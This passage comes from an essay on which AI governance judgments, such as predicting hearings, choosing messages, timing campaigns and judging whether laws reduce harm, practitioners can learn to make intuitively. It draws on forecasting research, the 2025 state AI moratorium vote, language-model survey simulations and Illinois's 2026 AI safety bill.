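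None of these experiments tested the long-run value of a law. Bergan's data end with legislators' votes, and would look the same if smoke-free workplaces had done no good. Hjort and colleagues followed their policy furthest, for up to two years, but they too measured whether governments adopted it. They had chosen reminder letters because other researchers had already shown that the letters work. Nobody yet has comparable evidence for most AI rules, so experiments on officials could make practitioners better at passing a rule without improving their choice of rule.

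### Learning from events that almost happened

Some events are too rare for experiments. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organisations learn from such events. Airlines, for example, have few crashes to study, so they also study near misses.

March and his colleagues treated each event as one draw from the many that could have happened. On this view, an organisation that learns only from the final result wastes most of the information in the event. It can also examine each decision along the way, collect interpretations from people who saw different parts of the event, and work out what might have happened if some detail had been different.

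Near misses are hard to interpret, however. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, one person may conclude that the system is dangerous and another that it works. March and his colleagues recognised this ambiguity and warned that members of an organisation can come to share a wrong interpretation.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

The 2025 defeat of the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation shows what the method can reveal. In May the House passed the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter there, and abandoned the deal about a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

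The final margin is a poor measure of how close the provision came to surviving, because senators have little reason to go on record defending one that has clearly lost. Even Cruz voted to remove it. A better way to judge is to imagine changing one earlier event at a time and consider whether the result would have been different.

If Greene had read the provision and voted no, the bill would have failed in the House that day. Republican leaders needed the bill for their tax cuts, so they would almost certainly have tried again, perhaps without the moratorium. Her mistake may have kept the proposal alive, but her no vote would probably not have settled the future of state AI laws.

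If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the moratorium's opponents would still have needed 51 votes to remove it, so the 47 Democrats and allied independents would have needed four Republicans to join them. An investigator can therefore count the Republicans who had publicly opposed the moratorium before she changed her mind. Four or more would suggest that it was already in serious trouble, while one or two would suggest that her decision mattered a great deal.

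Suppose, using invented numbers, that Blackburn was equally likely to keep or drop the deal, and that the moratorium had a 60 percent chance of surviving if she kept it and a 5 percent chance if she dropped it. Its overall chance would then have been about one in three, even though the final vote was 99 to 1. An advocate who took that vote as proof of overwhelming opposition could be badly unprepared for the next attempt.

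Hindsight biases such exercises. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think its ending had been likely all along, even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know it. An advocate who starts from the Senate's vote will find many signs that the moratorium was doomed and forget those that pointed the other way.

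As with requests to drafters, the best protection is a forecast written in advance. Without one, participants can each use their messages from the time to write down what they had expected, before they discuss it.

People also tend to imagine histories that flatter them. A group that organised phone calls will readily imagine the moratorium passing without those calls. It should also write out the history in which it made no calls and the outcome was the same, then look for evidence that favours one over the other. Imagined histories are not new observations. If someone believes that senators respond to phone calls, every history they write will reflect that belief.

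### Predicting a mentor's edits

People who already know how an office works can give much quicker feedback. Before handing in a briefing memo, a junior staffer can write down which paragraphs they expect the chief of staff to cut and which claims they expect to draw questions. The marked-up copy comes back within a day or two. A staffer who writes two memos a week can check about 100 sets of predictions a year, using work they were doing anyway. Without written predictions, the edits would still improve the memo, but the staffer could easily believe afterward that they had expected those edits all along.

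Probabilities make the exercise more informative. A forecaster's score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Larrick and Feiler's typical forecasters, who are 90 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time, also score 0.25, so their overconfidence cancels the entire benefit of their knowledge.

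A committee's reply is better feedback than a mentor's edit when the aim is to predict the committee. If a practitioner guesses that the committee's lawyers will say an amendment is outside the committee's jurisdiction, the reply shows whether the guess was right. An edit shows only what the mentor thinks, and the mentor's judgment is only as reliable as the feedback the mentor has had.

For instance, a learner might come to agree with a mentor 90 percent of the time on which of two bills will do more good. If the mentor is right 60 percent of the time and the learner's disagreements are random, the learner will be right only 58 percent of the time. But after years of being told "correct" nine times in ten, the learner will probably feel like an expert.

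Someone with 20 years in Congress may have seen thousands of offices respond to requests, and can teach a newcomer a lot about how they respond. But that person may have followed only a few laws long enough to find out whether they worked. Learners should therefore ask mentors how they found out they were right, and when they turned out to be wrong. ML researchers also rely on mentors' judgment, but they can sometimes test it with an experiment.

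### Replaying old cases with the ending hidden

Practitioners can use past cases to test their predictions against real outcomes without waiting. A colleague or an AI agent collects what people could have known about a bill on a certain date, such as its text, its sponsors, letters from interest groups and the committee's calendar. The practitioner predicts what happened next, gives a probability and then checks the actual outcome.

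Always predicting no change would have been right 69 percent of the time in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample. A practitioner who is right 80 percent of the time needs about 130 cases to show that they do better than that. At an hour each, those cases would take just over three weeks of full-time work, whereas someone who saw two outcomes a year would need 65 years.

What practitioners learn depends on which cases they practice on. A set of famous laws will contain far too many successes, and practitioners may already know the outcomes. A random sample of obscure bills avoids both problems. It also protects against hindsight in whoever prepares the files, who may unconsciously include documents that point to the outcome. Using a fixed list of documents for every case reduces this risk.

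Replays cannot correct judgments that depend on information missing from the files. For example, a practitioner won't learn to notice a staffer's hesitation from a committee calendar. Old cases can also teach patterns that no longer hold, as the campaign managers' lessons from 2018 would have. Practitioners can check for this by practising on cases from several periods and seeing whether their accuracy falls on the most recent ones.

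### Moving to where decisions come faster

Another option is to spend a year or two in a place where decisions are made more often. In the Southern legislature that Camp and colleagues studied, sessions lasted about four months, and 9 of the 16 veterans' bills had become law by the end of one session. A staffer who had predicted whether each bill would pass would have had 16 results by the summer. Because the same legislators decided all 16 bills, those results might be equivalent to only six or seven independent ones, but that is still far more than most federal campaigns provide in the same time.

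Small legislatures also give newcomers more to do and make individual reactions easier to see, but the lessons can mislead people who move on to larger ones. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, while members of Congress were each receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week by 2013. Someone who had learned in New Hampshire that three emails can change a vote would badly overestimate the effect of three emails to a member of Congress.

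Skills that depend on the general form of the work should transfer better. Writing a clear amendment, noticing when a sponsor has stopped pushing a bill, and working out who can block the bill are useful in most legislatures. A practitioner who moves can test whether their intuitions transfer by continuing to write down predictions in the new job. If their accuracy drops in the first few months, their intuitions need retraining.

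### Practising on simulated people

Language models give the fastest feedback. A practitioner can ask a model to answer as a thousand voters or as a sceptical committee lawyer, and get a response within minutes.

In some tests the simulations have been accurate. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, who also led the advertising study, and three colleagues had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect. They were about as accurate for unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not have seen in training.

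A practitioner choosing between two drafts of a message faces a harder problem. The effects in that archive came from many different experiments and varied widely, so large ones were easier to tell from small ones. If the drafts' effects varied only a fifth as much, the same prediction errors would reduce the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.3. The model would then pick the better draft about 60 percent of the time, whereas it would pick the larger of two effects drawn from the whole archive 82 percent of the time. Models have become far more capable since GPT-4, but a high score on a varied archive would still overstate how well they tell similar messages apart.

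Simulated respondents can also be too alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate people who had taken a large American political survey. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less, and the same prompt produced different results a few months later. An advocate who relied on a simulated survey could underestimate how many people strongly disagree with the majority.

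Models that play policymakers have similar limits. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions and in overall strategy. This limits the models' use in preparing for a negotiation, which requires predicting particular actions.

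The main danger is that learners will pick up the simulator's errors. If a simulated staffer is always persuaded by a well-sourced argument, a practitioner who rehearses 500 times will learn to bring more sources, and may be surprised by a real staffer who cares only about the member's next election. Because the 500 rehearsals all share one model's mistakes, they may provide no more information than a few independent results.

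Simulation is safer for generating ideas than for scoring them. A model can list 30 objections to a proposal in a minute, and the practitioner can prepare for the serious ones without knowing how often real people raise them. To test the model's predictions, the practitioner can have it predict before each real meeting whether the other side will agree to a specific request. If the model is right 70 percent of the time and guessing would be right half the time, about 47 meetings would usually be enough to show that it beats guessing. At García Martínez's pace, that would take less than six months.

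## Which governance judgments can become trustworthy intuition

After a meeting with a committee staffer, an AI policy advocate might conclude that the staffer liked the proposal, that the committee will hear the bill next month, that a message about jobs will win over the public, and that the law will make AI safer. The advocate may feel equally sure of all four, but has probably found out hundreds of times whether a staffer liked a proposal and never whether a law made AI safer.

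The table sorts governance work into eight recurring judgments. The delays and counts are rough estimates for one full-time practitioner who runs no special experiments. The verdicts apply to a practitioner with several years of experience and a habit of checking results.

| Judgment | Delay (estimate) | Results a year (estimate) | Noise | Nearest ML judgment | Verdict on intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
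| Explaining a technical point | Minutes | 100 or more | Low, if listeners restate the point | Debugging | Trust it |
| Predicting an institution's next procedural step | Days to weeks | 50 to 100 | Low | Predicting what a small change to a training run will do | Trust it within that institution |
| Reading a meeting | Days to weeks | About 100 | High for politeness, moderate for actions | Reading a training curve | Trust it about the listener's next small action |
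| Drafting acceptable wording | Days to months | 10 to 50 | Moderate | Designing an experiment | Trust it with familiar drafters |
| Choosing a public message | No clear result without a test | Almost none | Very high | Picking the better of two research ideas | Use it to make a shortlist, then test |
| Timing a push | Months to years | One to three | Very high | Deciding when to abandon a line of work | Treat it as a weak hint |
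| Predicting whether a policy will be adopted | Months to two years | A few of one's own, dozens of other people's | Moderate to high | Predicting whether a project will succeed | Start from how often such policies pass |
| Predicting whether a policy will reduce harm | Years, if ever | Fewer than one | Very high | Choosing a research direction | Rely on arguments and evidence instead |

Explaining a point and predicting procedure are the judgments that come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition, reliable cues and a chance to learn them. A practitioner who asks a staffer to restate a point learns within a minute whether the explanation worked. A prediction that a committee will schedule a hearing can be checked against what the committee does, and its rules, its calendar and its chair's habits all provide cues.

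Procedural predictions can still look better than they are, because most bills don't advance in most months. Practitioners learn more by scoring themselves only on bills that have a serious chance of advancing. If guessing would be right half the time on those bills, someone who is right 70 percent of the time could demonstrate that skill in about six months by making two predictions a week.

Practitioners get much worse feedback on timing, because someone who launches a campaign in March never learns how it would have done in September. Small timing decisions are an exception. Whether to call an office before or after a recess depends on that office's routine, which a practitioner can learn.

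In the table, trust in everyday judgments is based on the quality of their feedback, because there seem to be few direct tests of how well practitioners interpret meetings or predict hearings. Researchers have tested public messages and political forecasts much more thoroughly.

### Practitioners' guesses about public messages

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. About 23,000 people gave their opinions after reading messages on three issues or, in a control group, no messages. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and about 21,000 members of the public to predict how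 well each message had worked.

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that political practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at these predictions. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue made practitioners more accurate. Ninety-one percent of them said they were directly involved in developing messages, so they did not lack practice at writing them.

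The practitioners probably lacked feedback. After sending a message, a campaign may see donations, shares and eventually an election result, but none of these shows how far that message changed people's minds. The cues are also unstable, as lessons from one election failed in the next in the archive of campaign advertisements. *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford's notes on an interview with Broockman, reports that the practitioners also disagreed with one another, so they were not all following the same mistaken rule. Stafford suspects that campaigners judge an advertisement by their own reactions, even though they differ from the voters they need to persuade.

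Some of the poor performance may reflect noise in the measurements. The experiment produced 67,215 observations, or about 390 per message before subtracting the control group. On a yes-or-no question, that gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points before any statistical adjustment. Two messages may easily have differed by less than that, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have seemed wrong. Noise also shrinks any measured gap between veterans and newcomers, so the study is better evidence against a large benefit from experience than against a small one.

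### When experts did beat the public

A study of messages about masks seems to point the other way. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict the results of an experiment on Republicans and Democrats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiment compared seven messages with a baseline on four measures: attitudes to masks, intention to wear one, willingness to sign a pledge, and willingness to share it. Each forecaster predicted 56 effects, one for each combination of message, measure and party. Academics and practitioners made clearly smaller errors than laypeople.

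However, none of the seven messages had worked reliably for either party, so forecasters could have had very small errors just by answering "no difference" to every question. When Dimant and colleagues averaged everyone's predictions, the correlation with the 56 measured effects was −0.03. A separate analysis comparing each person's higher and lower predictions found a tiny positive relationship. The forecasters were much better at predicting what people would think and do after seeing only the baseline message, with a correlation of 0.82 across eight such measures.

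The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both, professionals were more realistic than the public about how little a message usually achieves, but showed little ability to pick the more effective message. Their realism is still useful, because an advocate who expects a 1-point effect will budget differently from one who expects a 10-point effect.

A third test is more favorable to practitioners. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, collected 14,076 predictions about attempts to reduce Americans' partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices, and support for political violence. They compared these predictions with the results of an experiment on about 32,000 people. Academics and practitioners both predicted more accurately than the public. Academics correctly identified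 more of the interventions that failed, while practitioners correctly identified more of those that worked.

Part of the practitioners' advantage may have been optimism, since someone who expects everything to work will correctly predict every success. But they were also better than academics at identifying the best performers, which optimism alone would not explain. Practitioners' sense of what persuades people can therefore be informative. It makes sense to have experienced practitioners draw up the shortlist and to use a survey experiment to choose from it.

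### Political forecasts over months and decades

Tetlock's work is the main reason for doubting long-range political intuition. His project, which Collins summarises in *Expert Political judgment*, ran for almost 20 years and asked experts to estimate the chances of three possible outcomes for each political or economic question. The experts had an average of 12 years' experience but were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did better than undergraduates, but neither long experience nor working in their own specialism made them more accurate. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object that critics have exaggerated these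 failures, and that the project did not show forecasting beyond five years to be futile. They scored old predictions about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, but not at predicting which borders would change. The sample included only 15 nuclear specialists, and only three countries changed status, so this is weak evidence that long-range skill exists, and even weaker evidence about which other topics it extends to.

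Forecasts over shorter periods can be much better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 predictions by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Most looked no more than about a year ahead. The analysts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 60 percent of the time. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's original project.

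Experience helped these analysts. In about 95 percent of pairs made up of one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had assigned the higher probability to the event that happened. For junior analysts, the figure was about 91 percent. The analysts were also underconfident, especially on hard or important questions.

The figures still don't measure raw intuition. Managers reviewed every forecast and usually consulted other experts, so Mandel and Barnes regard each one as the organisation's work. The analysts also wrote their own questions, and some were probably easy, such as whether either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to score, but including them at plausible values made the overall result only slightly worse.

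Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested something closer to intuition. He asked 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Many of the officials were officers on courses that colonels normally take. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only about 57 percent of the time. Their average squared-error score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent.

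The statements the officials considered more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Nearly all of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain, and those who expressed more certainty tended to be less accurate. Spending two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, a worthwhile gain, but that score was still worse than they would have got by always answering 50 percent.

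A governance staffer who follows one committee and argues about its next move with colleagues works much like an analyst who covers one region, looks a few months ahead and has to defend a number to a sceptical manager. When the same staffer gives an offhand opinion about another country's AI law, the situation is closer to that of an official answering a quick question on an unfamiliar subject. Friedman's questions were mostly about current facts and his respondents had little time, so his results do not measure how well officials perform after days of analysis.

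### Whether one's own project will work

Practitioners who ask whether a policy will reduce harm usually support that policy. Medical researchers who forecast their own clinical trials face a similar question, and they get much better evidence than a policy advocate does. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the lead researchers gave their trials an average 60 percent chance of meeting their main goal, and 43 percent met it. They gave a 72 percent chance of finishing on time, and 13 percent did.

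On the main scientific goal, the researchers' probabilities scored no better than answering 50 percent every time. Still, when comparing a trial that succeeded with one that failed, they had given the successful trial the higher probability 77 percent of the time. Someone with several policy ideas could similarly rank them by judgment, but assume that fewer will work than they would intuitively expect.

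Even this assumes that somebody eventually finds out which ideas worked. When the funder Open Philanthropy looked at old long-range forecasts, it found that many were too imprecise to score, while others depended on information that was private, unreliable or no longer available. The forecast "This law will make AI safer" has both problems unless the forecaster names a particular harm, a date and a comparison.

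Experts can't easily supply the missing answer by discussing it. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought specialists together with generalists who had good forecasting records. The specialists were more worried about long-run threats from AI, and neither side changed its view much after four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments. If a law's benefit depends on how large those threats are, a practitioner who is confident about the benefit has implicitly taken a side.

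### Three views of political experience

Repetition improves political judgment only if people see the results. Many practitioners, like García Martínez, who compares politics to tennis, regard it as a craft learned by repetition. The example of the senior Canadian analysts supports this view. So does the everyday observation that legislative veterans know who can stop a bill and when to ask for a favour, which few newcomers could work out from the rules. But years of writing messages did not help Broockman's practitioners predict which ones persuade.

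A more sceptical view is that experience mostly makes people more confident. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as people recruited online to take the same survey, even though their careers gave them good reason to judge uncertainty well. The medical researchers ran trials for a living and still expected nearly three quarters of theirs to finish on time. But the Canadian analysts got better with experience without becoming overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts became careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. If that is right, overconfidence depends as much on how an office treats predictions as on how long someone has worked there.

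On the third view, which is closest to Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise, political skill is real but limited to certain tasks. This explains why the same forecasters could know how little messages achieve without knowing which would work best. But a practitioner who uses this view to credit every success to skill and dismiss every failure as outside their area will never discover a mistake. Practitioners therefore have to set the boundaries of their area in advance, by counting how many results each task gives them.

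*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, also qualifies the third view. It reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. The people who forecast well tended to keep doing so over two years, and training in probability and working in teams were among the predictors of success. Few people could have had long experience of all those subjects, so the habits of starting from how often similar events happen and changing one's mind in small steps seem to carry over from one subject to another, while recognised patterns, such as a committee chair's way of stalling, do not.

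With that qualification, the third view fits the evidence best. It supports trusting a veteran's intuition about next week's committee meeting, but asking for reasons and numbers when the same veteran judges a law's effects.

### Mistaking persuasion for policy judgment

Persuading people gets much faster feedback than choosing policies, so practitioners tend to become good at persuasion first. For instance, ControlAI learned within weeks whether a briefing had won a signature, but nobody knows yet whether its proposals would reduce risk. Practitioners and their colleagues can then mistake success at persuasion for success at choosing policies.

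Suppose two advocates each promote 20 proposals, unable to tell which half would do good and which half would do harm. After some years, the more persuasive advocate has got eight passed into law, four good and four harmful, while the other has got two passed, one good and one harmful. The more persuasive advocate looks like the better judge of policy and may end up setting the organisation's priorities, though both chose proposals no better than chance.

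Persuasiveness also weakens the criticism that might expose bad choices. A reviewer who reads proposals alone might approve 70 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that one is good from 50 to 70 percent. If a gifted advocate presents the proposals in person, the reviewer might instead approve 90 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. Approval then raises the chance only to 53 percent, so the advocate learns less from it.

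An organisation can protect itself by getting written opinions before the advocate makes the case, or by having someone less invested present the proposal. The advocate can record predictions about people separately from predictions about the world. If 90 correct predictions are all about signatures and meetings, and none are about measured effects, they are evidence only of skill at predicting people.

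ML researchers can make the same mistake. Reviewers accept or reject a paper within months, so researchers may learn what reviewers like before they learn which findings hold up. But other teams can rerun the experiments, as they did with the optimisers.

### How long a learned pattern stays true

Even an intuition based on long experience can become unreliable when conditions change. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), American state laws on data centres did little for 15 years except give them tax breaks. That began to change in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 states enacted 28 data centre laws, many of which gave states more control over building and operation. A lobbyist who dismissed the prospect of such restrictions in 2024 would have had 15 years of consistent experience to go on, but would soon have been wrong.

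A change of government policy can have the same effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, but named child safety and data centres among the areas to leave alone. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same point in 2025. Laws on companion chatbots, which talk to users as friends or partners, rose from two in 2025 to 14. States almost stopped considering broad protections against discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado heavily cut back the law it had enacted in 2024. Brennen says only that federal pressure may have caused some of this, since chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention anyway.

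Procedures also change. Someone may have learned over several years that a committee always hears its serious bills in March. If new leaders move the deadline or send AI bills to a different committee, a bill with no March hearing may still be on track. The old rule will feel as reliable as before, because the person's memories of past sessions don't reflect the new procedure.

In both careers, AI progress can make a lesson learned from experience wrong. A researcher who learned in 2023 not to let a language model choose experiments was right about GPT-4, but the TasteVal results show that the same rule would be wrong for Claude Opus 5.5. In governance, the Trump administration has consistently opposed state rules for the most advanced models, but Brennen notes that it recently restricted or delayed releases of such models itself on national security grounds. An advocate who had learned that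 this administration would never hold back an AI company would not have expected that.

ML researchers can usually find out sooner that an intuition no longer holds, because they can rerun the old test on a new model. A governance practitioner has to wait for new cases, but can treat five or more misses in ten predictions as a warning. Someone who is normally right 80 percent of the time will miss that many only about 3 percent of the time, while someone whose accuracy has fallen to 50 percent will do so 62 percent of the time. Ten predictions take five weeks at two a week, but five years at two a year. For judgments about timing and adoption, practitioners therefore can't wait for a run of misses, and should distrust old patterns as soon as an election, a rule change or a new model alters the conditions behind them.

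Some intuitions should last longer than others. Knowledge of which senator can unblock a bill may lose its value when that senator retires. A good way of explaining how developers test a model may still work after several elections, because it depends mainly on what newcomers find confusing.

### Auditing "this bill will pass and it will help"

In 2026 the Illinois legislature considered the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large AI companies to have plans for reducing risk and to arrange yearly independent audits. A practitioner who had worked in the state capital for six years and followed dozens of bills might have said in March, "This bill will pass and it will help." That statement contains several judgments, which deserve different amounts of trust.

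Anyone judging the claim that the bill will pass should start with how often similar bills pass. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 144 (12 percent) became law. Only 28 of the new laws placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. States had enacted only 14 of more than 100 bills on companion chatbots by July 2026, even though both parties took up the subject that year.

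The practitioner's opinion should raise that figure by an amount that depends on their record. Suppose that in earlier years they predicted passage for about 60 percent of the bills that passed and 10 percent of those that failed. With that useful level of skill, their prediction that a bill will pass raises its chance from 12 percent to 45 percent, or close to even.

The same prediction would be much more reliable in some other legislatures. FiscalNote's *2026 states session recap report* (2026) shows that by mid-August, Colorado had enacted 70 percent of the bills introduced that year. If AI bills there did as well as the rest, a bill that the same practitioner predicted would pass would have a 93 percent chance of passing. States also differ on AI bills in particular. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* reports that in 2025 New York considered 76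 bills on the five most common AI topics and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. A practitioner who moved from Texas to New York without adjusting their predictions would be wrong very often.

The table splits the rest of the claim in the same way. All the probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the parts above it having come true.

| Part of the claim | Results the practitioner has seen | Trust in intuition | Illustrative chance |
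|---|---|---|---|
| A committee will hear the bill this spring | Dozens, in the same legislature | High | 90% |
| The legislature will pass it and the governor will sign it | Dozens, mostly other people's bills | Moderate, after starting from the base rate | 50% |
| The yearly audits will survive amendment | Perhaps ten comparable provisions | Moderate | 80% |
| No court or federal law will block it | Almost none | Low | 80% |
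| Companies will find capable and independent auditors | None | Low | 70% |
| The audits will reduce harm | None | Very low | 50% |

The first two lines multiply to the 45 percent chance of passage, and all six multiply to a chance of about 10 percent that the bill will pass and help. The practitioner could be good at judging each step and still have made a far too confident claim, because people assume a series of events is likely when each event is likely.

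The audits need a separate line because amendments can weaken the part of a bill that its supporters wanted, as they did with SB 53's whistleblower protections. Before Texas enacted a much-discussed AI bill in 2025, legislators removed many of its duties on private companies, according to MultiState. A practitioner who has compared drafts of earlier bills will have a fair sense of which provisions are vulnerable. Nobody in the state capital has comparable experience with the new federal task force or with judging whether enough qualified auditors exist.

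Experience barely helps the practitioner estimate the last line. If its true value could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the chance for the whole claim could be anywhere from 4 to 16 percent. Six more years in the same job would improve the practitioner's forecasts about hearings but would do little to narrow that range. Studying what audits have achieved in other industries would help more, as would asking an ML researcher whether outsiders can detect the dangers the audits are meant to find.

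ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the legislature passed the bill in May and Pritzker signed it on 6 July, with the yearly audits included. The practitioner can record one success for passage and another for the audit provision, though the two are not independent. The lines about blocking, auditors and harm should stay empty for now. If the practitioner instead remembers being "right about Illinois", a correct forecast about legislators will make the next claim about safety sound better founded than it is.

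A more honest version of the March claim would have been: "The committee will almost certainly hear this bill. It has about an even chance of becoming law. I think audits would help, for reasons I can explain, but nothing in my career has tested that." The practitioner can also check the claim about audits sooner by predicting how many of the first audits will find a serious problem the company had not disclosed, and how many of those problems the company will fix within a year. If auditors find problems and companies fix them, the law is at least working as its supporters intended. If the first audits find nothing, the practitioner will need someone with technical knowledge to judge whether the models were safe or the auditors were unable to detect the problems.
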